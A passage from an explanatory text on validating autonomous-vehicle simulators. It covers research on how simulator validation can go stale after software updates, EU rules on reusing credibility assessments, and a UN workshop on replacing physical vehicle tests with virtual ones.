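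Researchers who compare simulators with physical tests are more cautious. The track study by Fremont and colleagues and the mapping of 235 studies by Lambertenghi and colleagues suggest that validation applies to a particular system, place and kind of scenario, and that a new software version can make it outdated.

The EU rules require a simulation to be valid for each scenario, but allow manufacturers to reuse results from earlier credibility assessments. Reusing results for a brake model is sensible if the brakes have not changed, but it is much riskier to reuse the distance at which a network detects a pedestrian after the network has been retrained. A manufacturer could reasonably keep its vehicle measurements from one version to the next and repeat a smaller set of track tests on perception. That would take days instead of weeks, and the manufacturer could still run thousands of encounters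 in CARLA to check for new planning faults.

Regulators are also discussing whether virtual tests could replace some physical tests in other vehicle rules. GlobalAutoRegs describes a UN workshop where the United Kingdom and the European Commission presented a proposal based on Regulation 185, and OICA, the international carmakers' association, presented a "multi-layer" approach. Participants had not settled how to define levels of credibility, how large safety margins should be, or what qualifications authorities need to judge a simulator.
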